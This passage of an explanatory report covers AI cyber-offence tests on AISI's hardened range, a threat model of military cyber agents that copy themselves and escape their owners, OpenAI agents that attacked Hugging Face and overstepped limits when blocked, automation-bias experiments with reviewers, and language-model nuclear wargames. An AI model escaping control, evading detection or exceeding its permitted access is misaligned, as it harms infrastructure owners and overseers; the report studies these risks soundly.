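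The newest result is from Zero Energy, a better-defended network in which AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had gained administrative control of the network's research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault did not interrupt, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra 43 hours and $429.

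The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard Windows protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Centre also said many real networks may be less secure than this one.

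Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, supports this caution. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no success against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that holds more widely, models have become much better at breaking in while their ability to avoid detection has hardly improved, so an operator that monitors its network closely still has a good chance of catching them.

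### The argument about malware that nobody can recall

Military use could combine this ability with a weaker hold on the agent. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. They argue that such an agent could escape its owner's control and spread through the infrastructure that societies depend on. Their argument has four main premises:

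1. AI tools can already carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack. What remains is to join them under a program that reliably plans and directs the whole operation.
2. States have reasons to build such agents, to aim them at services such as electricity, fuel and water, and to field them before testing them fully.
3. An agent could copy itself to many machines, or run in pieces spread across them, and replace the pieces that defenders remove.
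4. Defenders monitor networks too unevenly to find every copy, so they could never be certain that they had removed the agent.

Unlike a drone that escapes its operators' control, software that spreads in this way does not eventually run out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar warned that removing it completely could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications infrastructure. They did not claim that such an agent existed, and in 2025 there was no public evidence that any state had deployed one.

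The 2026 evidence strongly supports the premise about ability. Dubber and Lazar considered independent planning the weakest link, but a year later OpenAI's agents carried out the whole Hugging Face attack without human direction and assigned work to one another. Zero Energy also supports this premise, although it did not test the models against defenders who respond.

The agents in these incidents belonged to companies and a testing institute, so the incidents are not direct evidence of what states will do. Dubber and Lazar argue from states' incentives. A small power, for example, might want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government or cut it off from the network. But a state that threatens an attack to win concessions has a reason to keep such a weapon under control, because it needs to be able to call the attack off.

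The premise about copying has the least support. OpenAI's agents kept running on OpenAI's computers, and activity on the message board fell sharply when many of the runs ended on 12 July. Dubber and Lazar concede that running a large model in pieces across distant machines would be slow and difficult, but they think a well-resourced state could solve this engineering problem within a few years. The agents' access, however, did outlast them. At both OpenAI and AISI, later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so ending a run did not undo its effects.

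The record on detection is mixed. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents' attack, and on 29 July it found another version of the research model still running, six days after staff reported shutting down all work with that family of models. A company that can lose track of models on its own machines would have much more trouble finding copies on other people's. Hugging Face, by contrast, expelled hundreds of cooperating agents within about two days.

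Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple programs that spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage even though they couldn't adapt. These cases show that malware can do great harm without being intelligent, but not that it is unstoppable, since a researcher halted much of WannaCry's spread within a day by triggering a stop condition in its code. An agent that could rewrite its own code might remove such a weakness, which is why the case for an unrecallable agent depends heavily on the premise about copying.

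### From test agents to weapons and networks

None of the agents in these incidents was running a weapon or a telephone network. Most were taking hacking tests with important safeguards switched off, so their rates of misbehaviour cannot be applied to an agent that repairs radio sites. The evidence is most relevant to other AI agents, such as those that researchers want to put in charge of mobile networks, and to military software that might use agents to plan or direct operations. It has little relevance to a drone's recognition software, which cannot write messages or look for passwords.

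Some of the test conditions would also occur in real use. An armed force that wanted a model for cyberattacks would presumably need the developer to turn off the filters that block them, as OpenAI and AISI did for their tests. Network maintenance involves many tasks that an agent cannot complete as instructed because a log is missing, a password has expired or a supplier's system is down. OpenAI's agents were most likely to overstep when they faced such obstacles, including in the spreadsheet task, which did not involve hacking.

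A maintenance agent's job is to change the live network, so it would not need to break out of a sandbox to reach it. It would need limits like those in MobiLLM, including a person's approval for configuration changes. In AISI's most serious case, the last barrier was the human maintainer who refused the code.

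## Experiments on people who oversee AI

Human review protects a system only if the reviewer can tell the AI's wrong recommendations from its right ones. Experiments can measure this because researchers choose which recommendations will be wrong and count how often people follow the wrong ones.

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the software raised no alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students using it followed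 the advice about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports only the narrower claim that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the reverse mistake by believing their system's wrong label for the aircraft.

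### How much a review removes

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. These figures are invented, as are the others in this example. The reviewer stops 30 errors, lets 70 through and discards 45 sound recommendations. Of the 925 that pass, 70 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 7.6%. As a formula:

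error rate after review = e(1 − d) ÷ [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and r is the share of correct ones that she rejects. The table compares this reviewer with others.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones passed | Right ones passed | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rejects 30% of wrong, 5% of right | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
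| Rejects 30% of everything | 70 | 630 | 10% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong, 5% of right | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

If a reviewer rejects 30% of correct and incorrect outputs alike, the outputs that pass are no more reliable than what the AI produced, even though the reviewer may look strict. An organisation needs to know both d and r to judge a review, because it can't tell from the number of rejections alone whether the reviewer is catching errors.

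The time spent on each recommendation also matters. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes one person 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, the pace that Israeli officers reported for Lavender. At 10 minutes each, it takes 167 hours, or about 21 working days. The extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the recommendations against.

### The aircraft-identification experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

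After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants each did ten test rounds. They had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

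Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn also combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and practical use of it into one score. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% for people with the highest scores. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot recognise its limits.

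These percentages measure all reliance on the AI, including helpful switches from a wrong answer to a right one. A separate analysis of people who had done poorly in practice offers better evidence that experience helps. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of the switches were improvements, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. The higher figure probably comes from few people, though, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

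The practice scores also limit what the experiment can show. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Many could barely do the task, so they had little basis for judging the advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that a public sample was suitable because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect such personnel to perform differently from the public. They and Resnick Samotin later tested this assumption.

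### Experiments with military personnel

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians.

The cadets also resisted wrong advice better. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, none of which had a significant effect of its own. The public sample therefore seems to overstate how often trained people follow wrong advice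 in this task.

It is less clear that military training made the difference. The civilians had answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely explanation but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is reasonable, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Cadets who respond to such descriptions would also respond to a supplier's exaggerated claims.

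The study reports similar rates of algorithm aversion in the two groups, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, but these figures are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, their total for the cadets is 516 rounds, which is close to the 524 or so easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have had AI advice of any kind. If the total includes rounds in which the AI agreed, many of these "rejections" were people keeping a right answer, and the true rate of aversion would be much lower.

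Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists classified 82% of cases correctly. When it was wrong, they got 46% right, and the least experienced got only 20%. Wrong advice misled the radiologists far more often than it misled the cadets. The mammograms were probably harder to check by eye than the aircraft.

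The largest of the military studies points towards aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

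This result usefully corrects the assumption that soldiers defer to machines, which Shereshevsky points out many legal scholars have repeated without testing. But the reported result concerns willingness to approve strikes, and doesn't show how many wrong targets participants caught. They could have approved fewer AI targets whether or not the targets were correct, like the reviewer who rejects 30% of everything. The result also doesn't refute the reports about Lavender, because people who are sceptical in a survey may behave differently when their commanders expect quick approval.

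A third possibility is that people ignore the AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in Australia in 2024. Each trainee played the operator of a remote-controlled gun, with orders to fire only at someone who showed hostile intent, and watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each. Some scenes had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

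The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. In one set of clips, trainees were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the person was holding a camera instead of a rifle, meaning they fired at someone who was no threat. Correct labels did not measurably reduce such mistakes. Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may explain why the trainees relied on their own eyes. The study could also have missed a moderate effect because its sample was small.

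In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Lushenko asked about trust, so his results give little evidence about whether these officers would notice an error.

### Time pressure, explanations and training

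Horowitz and Kahn's data provide only weak support for the widely held view that time pressure increases automation bias, which they treat as established by earlier research. Participants changed their answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aircraft. Participants who could not see an aircraft's tail had a good reason to take advice even without a time limit.

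Explanations have mixed effects. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between AI and human sources, and the abstract reports that people evaluated the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. Higher approval is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admissions test questions.

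Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes and an AI that suggested the way out. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quicker to verify, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. For a targeting officer, the equivalent would be a link to the original image with its date. A paragraph about why the model is confident adds to her reading without giving her anything to check.

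Training can also improve one skill but not another. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues found that a brief course helped US government intelligence analysts distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. They note that in earlier studies, training had helped people spot fakes but not recognise real images. Similarly, a course on AI's failures could lead people who review AI advice to reject more sound recommendations as well as more errors.

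A study in a setting closer to network operations gives some support for training that includes actual failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though still not always thoroughly enough. The sample was very small, but the task resembles that of an engineer who must decide whether to apply an AI's repair to a live network.

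### Changes to the review that have been tested

One option is to make reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of slowing people down, such as delaying the advice. In their experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction may well reject them.

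Deciding first can also make people less willing to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. There is therefore fairly good evidence that this method weakens the AI's influence, but weaker evidence that it improves decisions. Deciding first may also explain some of the cadets' resistance, because everyone in the aircraft experiments had to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

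Organisations can also require reviewers to find their own evidence, but this works only if the evidence is independent of the AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which concluded that the most effective designs encourage critical engagement and independent verification. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. This requirement is therefore one of the better-supported changes, although most of the participants were civilians.

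The case for giving reviewers less to do comes mainly from research on divided attention. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch for failures in an automated system during a simulated flight. Participants missed many failures of a usually reliable system when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. This directly supports relieving reviewers of other duties. It is less clear whether it also supports giving them fewer cases, though that would at least allow more time for each.

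AI increases the number of cases people have to review. In a US Air Force trial in 2025, machines produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*.

Planting known errors among the real cases addresses a different weakness, people's tendency to miss what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. In later experiments with simulated luggage X-rays, the team found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Airports use a related method, in which software inserts pictures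 of fake weapons into the X-ray images screeners check.

The evidence is strong for visual search, and applying it to AI advice is plausible but less directly tested. Planted errors may become more necessary as AI improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Planted errors would also let an organisation estimate its own d, which it cannot do from approval records. An army or a network operator would need a reliable way to remove each planted error before anyone acted on it.

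### From the laboratory to decisions under fire

Reviewers would probably perform worse in some real settings than they did in these experiments. About half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, so participants met errors constantly. An AI in service might be wrong once in a hundred cases, and Wolfe's results suggest that people would miss a larger share of its errors. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, too little time to develop the complacency that can build up over months of using a system that nearly always works.

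The easier aircraft rounds also gave participants everything they needed to catch a mistake, but a targeting officer may have only the AI's summary, or an image that an enemy has altered. Software that labels an aircraft as friendly or hostile is also much less persuasive than a language model that gives fluent reasons for a false conclusion.

Fear and exhaustion are harder to account for because they could make people either more or less likely to follow the software. A tired operator may approve whatever the screen shows, or may fixate on a threat and ignore contrary output from the software. Survey participants are in no danger and know that a wrong answer won't kill anyone, and it would be unethical to change either condition. The Israeli experiments reproduced the interface of a targeting system but could not reproduce an attack on the participants' own unit.

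Tests of individuals also leave out the organisation's influence. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those who wrote the procedures, even when no individual shows automation bias. They suggest testing whole teams. Military exercises could do this with real command posts, tired staff and planted errors, and would come closer to combat conditions than any survey.

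## AI models in simulated crises

A person who reviews an AI's advice can only accept or reject what it offers, so it matters what language models recommend in a crisis. Researchers study this with wargames, simulated conflicts in which players make the decisions that leaders or commanders would face. The players are usually officers and officials, but researchers now also use language models.

### The first studies, 2024

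In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an invented nation for 14 simulated days. The nations could negotiate, trade, build up their forces, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for easing tensions to 60 for a nuclear strike, and added up the scores to measure how far a conflict had escalated.

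All five models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, escalated early in the game, sometimes suddenly and with no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear strikes were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams and chose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation then simulated the same teams. The models' choices matched the experts' on about half of the actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, but how aggressive they were depended on whether the researchers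 asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for the team's decisions.

Newer models have replaced all of those in both 2024 studies, so the results are no guide to how current models behave.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most discussed recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced these three as well.

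On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Eight were concessions, and another returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions.

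Each action had a hidden value, and the side whose action had the higher value generally gained territory in proportion to the difference. A large enough lead won the game outright. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. In 16, at least one side threatened to destroy cities or went further. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

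| Model | Games at the tactical nuclear level or above | Games with a threat to cities or worse | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The figure of 20 games may overstate how often a weapon went off. It includes every action above a certain value, and two of those actions are threats against cities that involve no explosion.

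All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. According to the paper's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation both times and an accident raised it to all-out war, but some footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accident rule. If the main text is right, the two GPT-5.2 cases are poor evidence that the model would choose all-out war.

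No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting positions.

### Deadlines and signals

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40. GPT-5.2's behaviour differed the most between the two types of game. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one scenario, the side that held more territory after 15 turns won all the rights to a mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it had no more turns in which to recover, and won with a tactical nuclear strike.

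Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo, then added that "all options must be considered". None of the scenarios without deadlines came as close to inviting escalation.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of 320 games with four models, provides better evidence for the effect of a deadline. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, but in all of those in which the models knew play would last exactly ten periods. Game theory offers an explanation. Nobody can retaliate after the last period, so each side has a reason to attack in it. Each side can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack one period earlier, and so on back to the start. Letting the models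 communicate reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%.

In Payne's games, the models had a record of whether an opponent's recent actions had matched its announcements. Claude's actions matched 72% of the time, GPT-5.2's 75% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's actions reliably matched its announcements when little was at stake, but when the stakes were higher they went further than announced 60% to 70% of the time. Its opponents failed to adjust, despite having this record.

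The models also relied too heavily on an opponent's past restraint. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly announced stronger action than it took over 18 turns. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings were a bluff, and GPT-5.2 then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes.

Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, a category that includes announcements. For actions at the tactical level or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. Payne's own summary for King's College London and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both apply the 25% figure to actual nuclear use, which makes nuclear strikes look more effective than they were. Since both sides were models, none of these figures shows how a human opponent would respond.

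### What happens when the question changes

AI models rarely choose nuclear use when they have no game to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and the data company Scale AI, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 invented situations, 76 of which concerned how far to escalate a crisis. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2, so a difference in models cannot fully explain the contrast between their results.

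Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, obtained the opposite result by strengthening the incentive to strike. In his one-move game, a nuclear strike guarantees victory and the enemy cannot retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. With the military situation unchanged, adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt lowered the rate to 37%.

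Other researchers have found less escalation than they expected. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, set up a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states run by AI players. The states held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, made two simple, non-technical changes to the game Rivera and colleagues had designed, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that a careful user can restrain a model, but other simple changes could presumably make it less cautious.

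A model's recommendations also depend on which country it advises. Jensen and colleagues found that, averaged across the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. They point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

Doctrine is less likely to explain the results of an informal test of newer models by Fitoussi (2026), *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. He asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the strike would kill Iranians and in none of 32 when it would kill Americans. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, did not show this pattern.

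A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's pairs of models played their six games across different scenarios, so his results don't show whether a repeated game would end the same way.

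### How far the games resemble real command

Payne's rules reward escalation. The more forceful side gains territory, territory decides the winner, and deaths don't affect the result. Under these rules, the models' refusal to concede anything looks more like competent play than a preference for war. The rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, because GPT-5.2 played 40 quiet turns against itself under them. But the low rate of nuclear use in the multiple-choice study suggests that Payne's rules raised the rate considerably. A real user could create a similar incentive by accident, for instance by asking a model how to hold territory without mentioning what else matters.

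The models may also have treated the games as fiction. Touchent presented his test as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. Games may therefore exaggerate what a model would recommend in a crisis it treated as real. This is less reassuring for military planning, which consists largely of hypothetical scenarios.

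Most of these studies do not compare AI models with people. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his simulations remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in historical crises faced real destruction. Some human players, who face no such danger in a wargame, also use nuclear weapons. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a 2021 study which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

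*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models with how states behaved in real territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. That record is of little help in judging models on nuclear use, because no crisis between great powers has led to it, which Payne observes may be partly due to luck. Jensen and colleagues propose giving their questions to human experts, which would at least show whether the experts agree with one another more than the models do.

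The games also let the models decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a power that, as Payne points out, nobody proposes to give them. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of such decisions. The figure in headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* is therefore not an estimate of how likely AI is to start a nuclear war.

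### Why advice matters when a person decides

Military staffs already use language models. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes their wide use by the American military, including in the 2026 war with Iran. A leader in a crisis usually chooses from a few courses of action that her staff has prepared. If a model drafts that list, it influences her decision before she has considered any of the options, and even a leader free of automation bias cannot choose an option missing from the list.

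Jensen and colleagues asked models questions on arms control that allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. As a check, they repeated some of these questions with "none of the above" as a third choice. The models picked it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original choices did not allow. A leader who receives only two options from a model could miss a compromise in the same way.

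The number of people asking matters too, because the answers vary. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If five officers ask separately, the chance that at least one of them receives it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The option may then reach the leader even though the model usually doesn't recommend it.

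AI can also speed up a crisis, since it can produce recommendations within seconds, as it did in the US Air Force trial. A government that knows its opponent can plan this quickly may feel it has to act sooner, which leaves leaders on both sides less time. If their staffs then tell the model how little time remains, the results with deadlines suggest that some models would give more aggressive advice. No study has tested this whole sequence with real staffs.

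Staff can test for some of these effects before they pass the model's advice to a leader. They can ask the model the same question several times, remove the deadline, or swap the names of the countries. If the recommendation changes when the military facts have not, the leader should know before she decides.

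## Arguments for and against human control

People who review AI often miss its errors, so the case for human control cannot rest on their accuracy alone. Defenders argue that somebody must answer for killing, that the law of war requires judgement, that complex systems have accidents nobody foresaw, and that one fault can disable many machines at once. Critics reply that people are slow, that enemies can jam operators' radio links, and that people make mistakes a machine would avoid.

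### Responsibility for what a weapon does

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be costly, but a human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow considers who should face the charge instead, and argues as follows:

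1. An army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers who were not negligent cannot fairly answer for choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer either, because her orders influence the machine's choice of target without determining it.
4. The machine cannot answer, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
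5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Philosophers call this situation, in which no one can be held responsible, a responsibility gap. Sparrow's argument concerns machines that learn and choose in a fuller sense than existing weapons do. He compares them to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but are too young to be held responsible. He does not find a gap in existing long-range weapons, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will miss its target.

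Most replies challenge the premise about commanders. An officer who sends out a weapon she knows is unpredictable has made a choice she can answer for. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a blank cheque. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

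The blank cheque resolves Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the person has agreed to take the blame. But that agreement does not enable anyone to prevent the killing. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, and much weaker against a simple weapon under tight limits, where the officer can foresee most of what might go wrong.

Requiring human approval does not fully close the gap either. Sparrow gives the example of a pilot who relies on software to mark aircraft as friendly or hostile, and doubts whether the pilot is responsible if the software is wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator in such cases to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and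 its makers, even though she had little control over what happened. An officer who had 20 seconds to approve a target could easily end up in this position, since her name is on the approval.

### Judgement in the law of war

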